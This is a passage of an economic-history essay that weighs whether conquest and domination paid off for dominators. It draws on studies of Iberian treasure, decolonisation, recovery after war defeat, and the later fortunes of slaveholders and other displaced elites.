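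In the critique *Discussion* (2023), Campos, an economist at the Bank of Spain, points out that the inflow of silver grew gradually, with no clear starting date, and that other things also changed after 1500: new crops and diseases crossed the Atlantic, and Spain had colonies to run. The same calculation could equally be an estimate of the effect of colonising America. This is a serious problem for a paper about silver, but it matters less for whether domination benefits the conqueror, because a loss from colonisation in general would still be a loss from domination.

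### Portugal's gold

Portugal's history helps separate the effect of treasure from the effect of having colonies, because the country had been building an empire for about two centuries when prospectors found gold in Brazil around 1694. Its industry was growing by then. By 1680 it was exporting fine cloth to Castile, and a new woollen works at Covilhã employed 415 people. Brazilian gold production peaked at about 14,000 kilograms a year around 1750.

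Kedrosky and Palma used the account books of Portuguese hospitals, convents and other institutions to compare the prices of two baskets of goods. One held grain, wine, olive oil, linen and candles, which Portugal traded abroad. The other held meat, hens, eggs, soap and charcoal, which were too fragile, heavy or awkward to ship. Between about 1700 and 1720, the price of the second basket rose by over 30 per cent relative to the first, and in 1800 this relative price was still about 20 per cent higher than before the gold arrived. In London, the same ratio did not change sharply around 1700.

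Portuguese industry then declined much as the theory predicts. Yearly imports from England rose from £355,000 around 1700 to £1.3 million in the late 1750s, and by 1769 Portugal had only four textile factories. Some historians blame the Methuen Treaty of 1703, which guaranteed low Portuguese tariffs on English cloth. Kedrosky and Palma answer that the treaty restated rates Portugal had already promised in 1654, and that the Portuguese government signed it knowing the gold was coming. The Portuguese parliament, which had been active in the later seventeenth century, did not meet in the eighteenth.

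Kedrosky and Palma built their own synthetic control for Portugal, a weighted average of England (56 per cent), Spain (19), Holland (18) and France (8). Portuguese GDP per head was above this average around 1750 and over 40 per cent below it by 1800. Leaving out Holland and Spain, which had its own resource curse, made little difference. Portuguese GDP per head also fell in absolute terms, by a third between 1750 and 1800.

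Gold may not have caused all of this harm. The Marquis of Pombal, who in effect ruled Portugal from about 1755 to 1777, expelled the Jesuits, closing their schools. Portugal had about 20,000 pupils before the expulsion and did not have that many again until the 1930s. Kedrosky and Palma count this loss as part of the resource curse, because gold had freed the crown from parliament and left Pombal's power unchecked. But France and Spain also expelled the Jesuits in the 1760s.

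The two cases support each other, since the treasure arrived about two centuries apart and income rose and then fell both times. But they are not fully independent, because England makes up more than half of both artificial countries and Nuno Palma co-wrote both studies.

### Domination or the form of the loot

Treasure can do this kind of harm without conquest. Venezuela has had similar trouble with its own oil, while Norway has avoided it by putting its oil money in a national fund. Conquest mattered in Spain's case because it made the silver a windfall. If the Spanish had bought the silver with cloth, more silver would have meant more work for Spanish weavers.

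England and the Netherlands obtained much of their American silver and gold by selling goods to Spain and Portugal. *Goldilocks* (Chen, Palma and Ward, 2022) attributes more than half of Western Europe's growth between 1530 and 1780 to American silver and gold, which made money less scarce and so encouraged trade and investment.

They also attribute Spain's worse performance to treasure lost at sea. The treasure that crossed the Atlantic each year was worth about a tenth of Spain's money stock, so losing a fleet could set off a financial crisis that did lasting damage of 5 to 10 per cent of GDP. England, Holland, France and Italy each received only part of the flow and recovered quickly. Chen and colleagues estimate that eleven such disasters explain a third of the gap that opened between Spain and north-western Europe.

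Charotti and colleagues acknowledge that their 40 per cent figure for Spain does not come from a comparison with a world without American silver. They compare Spain with an artificial Spain made from countries that received the silver second-hand, so if silver made England richer, part of the gap may be England's gain rather than Spain's loss. The artificial Spain is in effect one that let another country conquer Mexico and Peru and then sold that country cloth. That may well have been the better bargain, but a country can only make it if another does the conquering.

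Britain and the Netherlands also made conquests, but these did not ruin their industries. One likely reason is that the inflows were smaller relative to the economy. Gold imports were worth about 5 per cent of Portugal's GDP in most years until 1770, whereas the colonial transfers that Nievas and Piketty count for Britain between 1800 and 1840 averaged about 1.5 per cent of its 1840 GDP a year. Another likely reason is that Britain built up foreign assets, as Norway has done with its fund, and money invested abroad does not push up wages at home.

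### What Portugal gained from the rest of its empire

Even if gold harmed Portugal, its empire as a whole may not have done. Costa, Palma and Reis used a model in which wages, farm productivity, rural industry and the growth of towns affect one another over time. They ran it once with the historical figures and once with colonial trade set to zero, and treated the difference in wages as the contribution of empire. In the version that they published in 2015, Costa and colleagues give these results:

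| Share of the real wage due to empire (%) | 1600 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portugal, counting gold | 4.3 | 7.4 | 17.0 | 22.8 |
| Portugal, without gold | 4.2 | 6.9 | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Spain, counting gold and silver | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| England | 0 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

By this measure Portugal gained more from its empire than any of its rivals did, and gold was part of the gain. Kedrosky and Palma explain the apparent contradiction by noting that the earlier model leaves out the resource curse. It treats gold like any other trade and doesn't allow for gold damaging industry or parliament. Both studies could be right if sugar and tobacco made Portugal richer while gold made it poorer.

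The two results can't simply be added together, though, and the studies disagree about why Portugal declined. Costa and colleagues attribute its long-term backwardness mainly to conditions at home, whereas Kedrosky and Palma blame the gold. So it is unclear whether Portugal in 1800 was richer or poorer for having had an empire. The result for Spain is less favourable, because even with silver counted purely as a benefit, its empire added less than 2 per cent to wages, which would not offset much of a loss.

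### A century of gain before the loss

Both countries gained at first. Spain did better than its artificial counterpart for about a century. Charles V, who ruled Spain when its soldiers conquered Mexico and Peru, died in 1558, in the middle of the boom. João V, who ruled Portugal from 1706 to 1750, spent much of his gold revenue on projects like the enormous palace-convent at Mafra. He died a few years before the economy began to stagnate.

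The later losses would have mattered much to a king only if he cared about very distant successors. If he discounted the future at 2 per cent a year, a loss in 1750 would weigh only about a twentieth as much as an equal gain in 1600.

Foresight was not enough to prevent the harm either. In 1701 João de Lencastre, a colonial administrator, warned that Brazil's gold would benefit England or the Netherlands instead of Portugal, as had happened with Spain's silver, but the gold rush continued. Most of the gold belonged to private individuals, and the fleets delivered it to about 2,300 of them. None of them could have saved Portugal's weavers by giving up their own share. The crown collected its tax on the gold and no longer had to negotiate with a parliament, which benefited the king even though it was bad for Portugal.

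## What countries lost when they lost an empire or a war

A profitable empire can still leave the ruling country worse off if that country comes to depend on it and then loses it. Decolonisation did not ruin Europe's colonial powers, though many European politicians in the 1940s expected it to. The two world wars did Europe far more economic damage, and even the defeated industrial countries usually recovered within about twenty years.

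### Giving up colonies

When the United States took Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in 1898, it did not expropriate Spanish property there. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura consider the measurable losses small, and some Spanish historians infer that Spain had gained equally little from keeping the colonies during the nineteenth century. The inference is weak because Spaniards who kept their plantations kept some of what colonial rule had given them.

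The Netherlands had more to lose. In the early twentieth century Indonesia contributed about 8 per cent of Dutch net domestic product, according to an article on Histori Bersama, a website that translates writing about Dutch colonialism. The economists J. B. D. Derksen and Jan Tinbergen put the share at about 14 per cent for 1938, including the extra activity that colonial income generated in the Netherlands. After Indonesian nationalists declared independence in 1945, a popular Dutch slogan was *Indië verloren, rampspoed geboren* (roughly, "the Indies lost, disaster born"). The Dutch feared sinking to the rank of Denmark, much as British and French writers had earlier warned that their countries would sink to the rank of the Netherlands without colonies. Denmark was in fact slightly richer per head than the Netherlands.

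The Dutch government fought two campaigns to keep Indonesia and gave up in 1949. Dutch income per head then grew by about 3.5 per cent a year until 1973. This disproves the prediction of ruin but doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because all of Western Europe was booming. Belgium kept the Congo until 1960, and by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, income per head rose about two and a half times in both countries between 1938 and 1973. If losing Indonesia had made the Dutch permanently 8 per cent poorer, their income would otherwise have risen about 2.7 times. Other differences between the two countries, such as the natural gas that the Dutch discovered in 1959, could easily hide a gap that small.

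The Dutch loss from Indonesian independence was probably modest because the income came mostly from property and not directly from political control. New Mandala's *Colonial rekening* describes a 1948 thesis by the economist Arnold Berkhuysen, who found that most of the money flowing out of Indonesia was a return on Dutch investments. Dutch companies could keep earning these returns as long as an independent Indonesia let them. The Netherlands also made Indonesia take on 4.5 billion guilders of debt in 1949, according to an article on Histori Bersama. Indonesia repudiated the remaining debt in 1956 and then nationalised the Dutch companies, but by then the Dutch economy had had several years to adjust.

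Britain is harder to judge, because its economy had turned towards the empire just before the empire ended. After 1914, war and depression disrupted world trade, and European governments used tariffs and currency blocs to tie their economies to their colonies. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura think these ties were better than having little foreign trade, but worse than open trade would have been. Protected colonial markets let Europe's older industries survive without becoming competitive, and French and Portuguese families paid more for colonial food.

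Britain's income per head grew by about 2.4 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, roughly half the rate in West Germany and Italy, which had lost their colonies by 1945. West Germany and Italy started out poorer and had more catching up to do, which is enough to explain the difference. Losing the empire might also have held Britain back, as might the habits that British exporters had acquired while they had it.

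### Wars to keep colonies

France and Portugal fought much longer wars than the Netherlands. The French army fought in Indochina from 1946 to 1954 and in Algeria from 1954 to 1962. About 25,000 French soldiers died in Algeria, along with hundreds of thousands of Algerians. French output per head kept growing quickly, at about 4 per cent a year, but France had to replace its constitution.

In May 1958, settlers in Algiers stormed the headquarters of the colonial administration because they feared that a new government in Paris would negotiate with the rebels. Army commanders sided with the settlers. Paratroopers from Algeria seized Corsica, and officers prepared to land troops near Paris. To avoid a civil war, the National Assembly brought Charles de Gaulle back to power. By October the Fifth Republic, which had a much stronger president, had replaced the Fourth. The settlers and officers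 had expected de Gaulle to keep Algeria French, but he negotiated its independence.

Portugal fought in Angola from 1961, in Guinea-Bissau from 1963 and in Mozambique from 1964. By the early 1970s the armed forces were taking about 40 per cent of the government's budget. Income per head had still been growing by more than 5 per cent a year, so the government could apparently afford the wars, but its officers no longer wanted to fight them. On 25 April 1974 a movement of mostly junior officers overthrew the dictatorship in a day, and nearly all the colonies were independent by the end of 1975. More than half a million settlers came to Portugal, many of them without their property.

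Spain had an earlier and bloodier experience of this kind. It kept some poor territory in Africa after 1898, and Francisco Franco launched his 1936 rebellion from there, helped at first by hard currency from the colonies. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura also blame Spain's imperial tradition for a legacy of protectionism, nationalism and militarism that prolonged the country's backwardness until the 1960s. If they are right, colonies that were worth almost nothing to the Spanish economy helped to cause enormous harm. But Spaniards were also fighting over land, religion and regional autonomy, so it is hard to say how much the colonies contributed to the civil war.

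In all three countries, soldiers whom the government had sent to hold colonies turned against it. This seriously endangered the regime, but the danger would not appear in national income figures. The population did not always lose, since the Portuguese gained a democracy as a result.

### What happened to Europe's foreign wealth

Europeans' foreign wealth was worth about 70 per cent of Europe's GDP in 1914 and had vanished by 1950. WID.world's *Colonial extraction and unequal exchange have shaped two centuries of North-South inequality* (2025) notes that the United States partly replaced Europe as an owner of foreign assets between 1920 and 1970. Decolonisation was probably not the main cause of Europe's loss, because Europeans still ruled most of Africa in 1950.

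The main cause was war. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura cite an estimate that the First World War cost Europe four to five times its entire output in 1913, counting military spending, destroyed property, and workers killed or disabled. Britain and France paid for wartime imports by selling foreign assets and borrowing abroad, both of which reduced their net foreign wealth. The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's debts in 1918, which cost French savers a great deal, and the Allies confiscated German property abroad. Inflation and the defaults of the 1930s reduced the value of much of what was left. Britain sold more assets during the Second World War to buy American supplies.

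The new governments of former colonies nationalised other European property, but much of this happened after 1950. So the loss of Europe's foreign wealth was a cost of empire only to the extent that empire helped cause the world wars. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura think it helped cause the war in 1914.

### The phoenix factor

Countries that lost major wars at first fell far below their pre-war growth trend, but the effect faded over 15 to 20 years, according to *The Costs of Major Wars* (Organski and Kugler, 1977). The study examined 32 cases and compared each country's power after the war, measured mainly by national output, with an extension of that trend. War had little effect on winners and neutral countries. Organski and Kugler called the losers' recovery the phoenix factor.

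The simplest explanation is that war destroys buildings and machines more easily than it destroys knowledge. Suppose that output depends on capital raised to the power of one third, a common assumption in economics. If a country loses 40 per cent of its capital but keeps its workers and their skills, its output falls by

1 − 0.6^(1/3) ≈ 16 per cent.

Capital is now scarce, so the return on an extra machine is about 40 per cent higher than before (0.6^(−2/3) ≈ 1.41). Investment is unusually profitable until the country has rebuilt, which takes a long time. *The economic consequences of war* (Chupilkin and Kóczán, 2022) cites research finding that France, Germany and Italy each lost between a fifth and two-fifths of their capital between 1939 and the end of the Second World War. They needed 20 to 25 years to catch up with their earlier trend.

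The economist Mancur Olson offered a political explanation, that cartels, unions and other lobbies accumulate in a stable country and slow its growth, and that defeat sweeps them away. Kugler and Arbetman (1989), in *Exploring the "Phoenix Factor" with the Collective Goods Perspective*, tested this and rejected it "somewhat reluctantly". Countries that suffered more economic destruction recovered faster, but the destruction of their political structures did not help explain the difference. The economic result is less surprising than it may sound, since a country that has fallen further has to grow faster to get back to the same place in the same time.

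Recovery also depends on how developed a country was before the war. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues, 2013) examined the most severe international and civil wars after 1920 and found that all the countries involved regained their lost population. The most developed recovered economically within a generation, less developed ones recovered only in part, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty. Defeat did longer-lasting political damage in nineteenth-century Latin America. The Loop's *What Ukraine and Russia might look like after the war* describes research which found that defeated societies there tended to lose faith in their leaders' wartime reforms and dismantle the state, while the winners consolidated theirs.

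A country that returns to its old growth path does not recover the output it lost in the meantime. If output starts at half of its trend level and the gap closes steadily over 20 years, the country loses five years of trend output (an average gap of 25 per cent over 20 years). Most of the people who bore that loss were alive during the war. By the time their grandchildren were working, the loss might no longer be visible in national income figures.

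### Germany and Japan

Germany and Japan attempted conquest on an enormous scale and suffered total defeat. Germany had also lost a major war a generation earlier, so we can compare what followed each defeat. The figures in this table are approximate, and historians' estimates vary.

| | Germany after 1918 | Germany after 1945 | Japan after 1945 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 2 million soldiers | 6 to 7 million soldiers and civilians | 3 million soldiers and civilians |
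| Territory | 13% of its land in Europe and all its colonies | A quarter of its 1937 area; the rest split into two states until 1990 | Korea, Taiwan and the rest of its empire |
| Reparations | 132 billion gold marks demanded, some 20 billion paid | Factories, goods and foreign assets, with the heaviest burden in the Soviet zone | $1 billion to four Asian countries, besides foreign assets |
| Outside help | American loans in the 1920s | $1.4 billion of Marshall Plan aid to West Germany | $2 billion of American aid |

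Income per head in Germany and Japan fell by about half or more at the end of the Second World War, but by the mid-1950s it had passed its pre-war level in both countries. Between 1950 and 1973 it grew by about 5 per cent a year in Germany and 8 per cent in Japan, faster than in Britain or the United States. Germany, Italy and Japan recouped only a fraction of what they had invested in their colonies, and O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura conclude that the material benefits of empire fell far short of the costs for all three. But they also think the three countries had invested too little in their colonies for the loss to slow their long-run growth much.

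Bombing had done less harm to German industry than the ruined cities suggested. The economic historian Werner Abelshauser estimated that the western zones had about a fifth more industrial capital in 1945 than in 1936, because of heavy investment before and during the war. The Allies then began dismantling factories, but in the west they repeatedly cut the programme back and ended it in 1951. The Soviet Union took far more from its smaller and poorer zone, first machinery and then newly made goods, until 1953. East Germany grew more slowly than West Germany, but it also had a planned economy and received no Marshall aid, so reparations can't explain the whole difference.

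Aid probably mattered less than people often think. Britain and France each received more from the Marshall Plan than West Germany did, and Kugler and colleagues judge foreign aid incidental to the recovery of the most developed countries. Other concessions may have mattered more. In 1953 West Germany's creditors agreed to cancel about half of its foreign debts and postpone most claims for war reparations, although West Germany compensated victims of Nazi persecution. Japan paid its reparations largely in Japanese goods and services, which gave work to Japanese firms, as did American orders during the Korean War.

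Germany suffered little physical destruction in the First World War, because most of the fighting took place elsewhere, but it did worse after 1918 than Germany and Japan did after 1945. Hyperinflation wiped out savings in 1923, income per head did not clearly pass its 1913 level until about 1927, and the Depression then brought it down again. Reparations were part of the problem, but Germany financed much of what it paid with American loans on which it later defaulted. It also had to export while tariffs were rising and war debts remained unsettled, whereas after 1945 Germany and Japan could sell to rapidly growing and increasingly open markets.

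The lasting effect of defeat depended a good deal on what the victors chose to do. In 1944 the US Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, proposed stripping Germany of its heavy industry. The victors could have done this, and might have if the western Allies had not wanted Germany and Japan as partners against the Soviet Union. A would-be conqueror could not have counted on such lenience. But a harsher peace did not guarantee lasting weakness. Germany invaded Poland 21 years after the armistice of 1918, about as long as the defeated countries Organski and Kugler studied took to recover.

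National income figures also leave out the penalties that did last. Millions of Germans from the eastern provinces and elsewhere in Eastern Europe never regained their homes, and East Germans lived under a dictatorship for another forty years. Many of these people were children when Hitler took power in 1933, or had not yet been born.

### What wars usually cost

Most wars are much smaller than the world wars. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 60 countries since 1870 to measure how war usually affects output. It identifies 694 cases of war breaking out in a particular country, about a third of them in wars between states, and has usable economic data for 220 of these cases. It tracks output in three groups: countries with fighting on their own soil, other countries taking part in the war, and countries that stayed out.

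In a war of average intensity, the dead, wounded, missing and captured equal 2 per cent of the pre-war population of the country where it is fought. Output in that country falls close to 10 per cent below its earlier trend after about four years, and prices rise about 20 per cent above theirs. Output is still about 5 per cent below trend after eight years and takes about 12 to recover fully, so the loss is heavy but usually lasts less than a generation.

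Countries that fight only on foreign soil lose no output on average. They do worse if they lose the war, or if they traded heavily with the country where it takes place. The evidence on defeat is fairly thin, because only 30 of these cases are defeats, compared with 117 victories. Trade also spreads the damage to countries that stay out. If a country's imports from the war zone were worth 3 per cent of its GDP, its output falls by about 2 per cent.

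Federle and colleagues find that the country that starts a war is much less likely than others to have the fighting on its own territory. When Italy attacked the Ottoman Empire in 1911, for example, most of the fighting took place in what is now Libya, so the study counts Libya as the war zone, not Italy or Turkey. An attacker that keeps the war abroad leaves most of the economic damage to the people it attacks, which weakens the idea that war punishes aggressors.

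An attacker's own citizens can be worse off even if its output is stable. Military spending in these countries rises by as much as 2.5 per cent of GDP. Tanks and shells count towards GDP, so if total output stays the same while military spending rises, less is left for civilians unless the country imports the difference.

Chupilkin and Kóczán reached similar results using synthetic controls to estimate what countries' incomes would have been without war. The year after a war on its own soil, a country's income per head was more than 7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, whereas countries that had fought abroad showed no clear loss and perhaps a small gain. Five years after the war, most losers had no statistically clear loss of income; 27 per cent did, compared with 7 per cent of winners. The share was 13 per cent among countries or groups that had started the war and 17.5 per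 cent among the others. These figures include civil wars, and with data this noisy some real losses would go undetected.

João Monteiro's *Discussion of "The Price of War"* (2025) breaks down the 5 per cent shortfall in output that remains eight years after a war begins. Productivity has recovered by then but capital is about 5 per cent too low, so labour must also be about 5 per cent too low, even though the population has hardly shrunk. Monteiro suggests that some people have stopped working and that skilled workers have emigrated. He also notes that investment stays low even though scarce capital should make it profitable, perhaps because credit and imported machinery have become expensive. The simple explanation of the phoenix factor assumes that countries can borrow and rebuild freely, which may be truer of rich countries with generous allies than of others.

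### Empires that ceased to exist

Economists can't measure the recovery of a country that no longer exists. Federle and colleagues use present-day borders, and when a state has broken up, they assign its military records to its largest successor. This is a sensible way to compare output over time, but it means the end of Austria-Hungary appears in the data only as a change in the output of the places it governed.

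Defeat in 1918 ended Austria-Hungary, which had about 50 million people in 1914. The new Austrian republic had about 6.5 million, and Hungary lost roughly two-thirds of its territory. The peace treaties also broke up a large free-trade area, and the new states put tariffs on one another's goods. Vienna still had banks that had served the whole empire, and the failure of the largest, Creditanstalt, in 1931 helped to spread the Depression across Europe. Austria's people eventually recovered, and the country is now among the richest in the world.

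The dominator is harder to identify in a land empire. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura note that historians of the Habsburg and Russian empires doubt whether the distinction between metropole and colonies makes sense there. Czech and Polish soldiers also died for the Habsburgs, and the end of the empire meant independence rather than a penalty for many people in the provinces.

The Ottoman Empire lost its provinces because it had joined the losing side in the First World War, and none of these empires fell because other countries objected to empire itself. Britain and France took over most of the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces and divided Germany's colonies with their allies, so both had larger empires after the war than before it.

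The Ottoman dynasty had ruled for about six centuries when Turkish nationalists abolished the sultanate in 1922. The Turkish republic took on a large share of the empire's foreign debt, which its taxpayers finished paying off in 1954.

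## What happened to the fortunes of slaveholders and other ruling minorities

The families who profited most from domination can be ruined even if their country recovers from a defeat, or keep their position even if it stays poor. The best evidence on such families comes from the American South. The Civil War of 1861 to 1865 freed about four million enslaved people there, and their owners received no compensation outside Washington, D.C.

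### Three generations of slaveholding families

In 1860 enslaved people, whom the law counted as property, made up about half of the South's wealth. Only about a fifth of white households owned enslaved people. By 1870 the wealth of white Southern households had fallen by 38 per cent at the median and 75 per cent at the 90th percentile. *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) follows slaveholders, their sons and their grandsons to see how long the losses lasted.

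The 1860 census recorded how much property households reported, and a separate schedule listed slaveholders and the people they held. The lists had no common identifier, so the researchers matched them by name and county. They rejected a match if the household reported too little personal property to have owned that many people. They matched about 175,000 of the 422,000 slaveholders on the schedule. They then used name, age and birthplace to search for the same men in the 1870 census, their sons in 1900 and their grandsons in 1940. They found about a fifth of white Southern household heads in 1870.

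Large slaveholders were already richer than other people, so the study compares families at the same percentile of wealth in 1860. Suppose two families each had $20,000, at a time when slaveholders paid about $800 for a person. One family enslaved 18 people, priced at $14,400 in total, and the other enslaved one person and owned a lot of land. Emancipation removed 72% of the first family's wealth and 4% of the second's. Any later gap between such families should mostly reflect the loss of slave wealth.

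The next table gives the results, converted from logarithms to percentages. Each figure compares a group to equally rich families who had held one person in slavery.

| People held in 1860 | Fathers' wealth, 1870 (%) | Sons' estimated wealth, 1900 (%) | Grandsons' estimated income, 1940 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–3 | −8 | +1 | +2 |
| 4–5 | −19 | 0 | +2 |
| 6–8 | −21 | −2 | +2 |
| 9–17 | −33 | −7 | +3 |
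| 18 or more | −39 | −12 | −5 |

The fathers' full losses were larger, because the comparison families had also lost slave wealth. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Leah Boustan said that even the smallest slaveholders lost about 20 per cent more than similarly rich families with other kinds of property, and that the largest lost 50 to 70 per cent more.

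Most of the sons had caught up by 1900, but the sons of the largest slaveholders were still 12 per cent behind. None of the differences for grandsons is statistically significant. In an earlier version of the study, a 2019 working paper, Ager and colleagues found smaller losses for the largest slaveholders, a complete recovery by their sons, and grandsons who overtook their peers in schooling and occupation. In the published version, they say the sons "almost entirely" recovered and the grandsons converged.

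Some of this recovery is to be expected. In other studies of fathers and sons, sons' wealth usually differs by about 3 or 4 per cent for every 10 per cent difference in their fathers' wealth. For the largest slaveholders the figure is a little under 3 per cent, so their sons recovered at close to the ordinary rate. The sons of smaller slaveholders did better.

The later figures are also less reliable than the earlier ones. The 1900 census did not ask about wealth, so the researchers gave each son the typical 1870 wealth of men with his occupation in his county or state. A farmer on a thriving plantation and a farmer on a ruined one therefore count as equally rich. The researchers may also have followed the wrong man in some cases, which would make differences between families look smaller than they were. This risk is greatest for the grandsons, whose figures depend on the most matches, though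 stricter matching gave similar results. The sample of grandsons is also small, so the true figure for the largest slaveholders' families could be anywhere from 16 per cent behind to 7 per cent ahead.

The slaveholders' descendants also caught up only with other white Southerners, who had fallen far behind the North. Among families in the upper half of the 1860 wealth distribution, white Southerners whose surnames were uncommon among slaveholders had 44 to 68 per cent less wealth in 1870 than equally rich Northerners. Their grandsons' estimated incomes were still 22 to 30 per cent lower in 1940. The working paper attributes this lasting gap mainly to slow growth in Southern farming and industry rather than the loss of slave wealth. If slavery helped cause that slow growth, it did impose a lasting cost on the white South, including families who had never owned anyone.

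### How the sons recovered

Ager and colleagues think that connections between elite families helped planters' sons. A son who wanted to open a shop or a textile mill needed capital, but his family could no longer borrow against enslaved people, who had been a major form of collateral. A father-in-law who had lost less than his own family could lend him money or offer him a job.

The evidence that marriage helped slaveholding families recover their wealth is suggestive. Census takers did not record wives' maiden names, so Ager and colleagues guessed at a wife's family from her first name, age and state of birth. On this basis, the sons of likely slaveholders married women whose fathers had held 1 or 2 percentage points more of their estates as personal property, which included enslaved people. These fathers-in-law had been 5 to 10 per cent richer than comparable ones in 1860, but most of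 that lead was gone by 1870. In the published version, Ager and colleagues say only that marriage networks and elite connections "may have aided" the recovery.

Historians' studies of particular places disagree. Dwight Billings found that planter or other landed families owned more than 60 per cent of North Carolina's textile mills, but a 1921 study of 254 Southern industrialists concluded that about 80 per cent came from families that had not owned slaves.

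The evidence for inherited skills is weaker. Running gangs of enslaved workers was poor preparation for bargaining with free tenants, who could leave. In the working paper, sons also recovered in counties that grew little cotton, where sharecropping was less common. They recovered in towns too, where the comparison families included merchants and manufacturers who presumably had plenty of business skill. The results hardly changed when the researchers compared only people with the same surname, which should remove some inherited differences in ability. But many unrelated families share a surname, so this is a weak test, and ability could still have played some part.

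The planters also kept most of their land. Andrew Johnson, who became president in 1865, at first talked of confiscating large estates, but by 1866 this had become unlikely. Land prices in the Deep South had fallen by 60 per cent by 1870, but the land still gave its owners an income and power over their tenants. Few of the people they had enslaved received any land. Collins and Holtkamp (2025) report that only 7 per cent of Black household heads in the United States owned land in 1870.

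Former slaveholders kept much of their political power too. *Long Shadow of Slavery*, a study of Texas legislators from 1860 to 1900, found that men from slaveholding families held more than half the seats in nearly every legislature until the late 1890s. Southern legislatures restricted Black workers' movement through vagrancy laws and gave landowners first claim on their tenants' crops. It is hard to separate the effects of these advantages because the same families tended to have the land, the connections and the seats.

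### Abolition with compensation

Southern slaveholders do not seem to have expected their losses. The price of an enslaved person more than doubled in the 1850s and peaked in the summer of 1860. Some buyers expected peace or a Southern victory, and others thought even a victorious North would pay slaveholders for emancipation. Moderate abolitionists had proposed such payments many times, and slaveholders had rejected them.

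In 1833 the British Parliament granted slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending. Roughly half of the money went to people living in Britain. The enslaved people received nothing, and most of them had to go on working for their former owners without pay until 1838, under a system called apprenticeship. The government borrowed most of the £20 million, and taxpayers, including some descendants of the enslaved, finished paying off the debt only in 2015.

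The compensation was only partial, so some owners still lost money, and these losses may have harmed their children in ways that wealth data would miss. In the Cape Colony, now part of South Africa, Igor Martins, Jeanne Cilliers and Johan Fourie found that slaveholders' sons lived shorter lives if their families had received less compensation.

In other places, the enslaved themselves compensated slaveholders for abolition. France made Haiti compensate the former slaveholders there. Several northern American states freed only the children of enslaved women, and only after 25 to 30 years, by which time their work had more than repaid the owners for raising them. Slaveholders had little to fear from abolition on such terms.

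### White South Africans after 1994

White South Africans lost political power in 1994 but kept most of their property. The negotiated settlement protected property rights and the jobs and pensions of civil servants. The new government planned to transfer 30 per cent of white-owned farmland within five years but fell far short. In 2017 a government audit found that white people still owned 72 per cent of individually owned farmland.

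South Africa's racial income gap widened until 2005, according to Czajka and Gethin's *Racial Inequality and Redistribution in Post-Apartheid South Africa*, which combines surveys, tax records and national accounts for 1993 to 2019. International sanctions had ended, and average income rose quickly for much of that time, by 35 per cent up to the mid-2000s according to the paper's 2025 version. White people therefore seem to have done well in the first decade after apartheid. The ratio of white to Black pre-tax income later halved, largely because the highest Black incomes grew fast.

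In 2023 the average white-headed South African household still had 4.7 times the income of the average Black African-headed household (R676,375 compared with R143,632), according to Stats SA's *Income & Expenditure Survey (IES) 2022/2023*. The gap per person is wider because Black households tend to be larger.

White households may have become poorer in absolute terms more recently. Daily Investor's *Cyril Ramaphosa celebrates as white and Indian household incomes decline* reports that their incomes fell between 2006 and 2023, while Black African households' real incomes rose by 46 per cent. Stats SA's *South African Households Spend R3 Trillion Annually* shows white-headed households' real spending falling by 20.7 per cent from 2015 to 2023, but notes that the households surveyed may have under-reported their spending. Even if their spending did fall, it fell two decades after apartheid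 ended, when the whole economy was weak. Seventy-eight per cent of white-headed households were still in the top fifth by spending.

### Settlers expelled from Africa

Roughly 800,000 people, most of them of European descent, left Algeria for France in 1962. Many abandoned their homes and businesses, and the Algerian government nationalised the remaining French-owned farms in 1963. When Portugal's African empire ended, settlers fleeing to Portugal increased its population by more than 5 per cent within about a year.

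These settlers lost land, homes and political privilege at once, but they arrived as citizens of a European state. France gave them allowances, loans and help with housing, and from 1970 passed laws to partly compensate them for their property. Portugal was poorer and in the middle of a revolution. It put families up in hotels and found posts for colonial officials, but it held the new African governments responsible for compensation, and most settlers never received any. Those who went to Portugal had more schooling on average than the rest of the population, which helped them find work.

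France's booming economy absorbed the newcomers quickly. The economist Jennifer Hunt estimated in 1992 that they made up 1.6 per cent of the French labour force in 1968, and that their arrival had raised unemployment among other workers by at most 0.3 percentage points. These estimates don't measure how far the settlers themselves recovered. To measure that, researchers would need to know what each family had owned in Africa and compare the family with similar ones that had lost nothing, as Ager and colleagues did for the South.

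Most of Algeria's Europeans were clerks, shopkeepers and manual workers rather than great landowners, and their average income was lower than that of people in mainland France. Some had fiercely supported colonial rule, but the ministers in Paris who had sent the army to Algeria kept their homes when the war ended.

### China's pre-revolutionary elite

The Chinese Communists took far more from landlords and rich peasants than the Union took from slaveholders. During the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, they redistributed over 40 per cent of the country's farmland and killed perhaps one or two million landlords. Survivors and their children carried a "bad" class label. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, the government closed schools and later admitted students to university largely on political grounds, which kept most of these children out. The landlords' history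 shows how much of a family's position can survive a government's attempt to destroy it, although they were neither foreign conquerors nor slaveholders.

Alberto Alesina and co-authors used old land records and modern surveys to study the effects of the revolutions in *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020). The revolutions removed the elite's advantage for the generation that grew up under them, but it later returned. The grandchildren of the old elite earn about 16 per cent more than other people and have about 11 per cent more years of schooling. Alesina and his colleagues think that families passed on skills and attitudes to work and education, and that kinship networks survived.

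A 16 per cent income advantage is probably much less than the landlords once had, so the recovery is only partial. It also came after the government restored university entrance examinations in 1977 and allowed private business again. Until then, these families had little chance to turn an interest in education into degrees or income.

The fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644 had a similar result. Shiue and Keller (2025), in *People versus Places*, found that elite families kept their status even though the worst-hit regions suffered for generations. Families more exposed to the destruction seem to have turned to careers in the civil service, which was open to those who passed its examinations.

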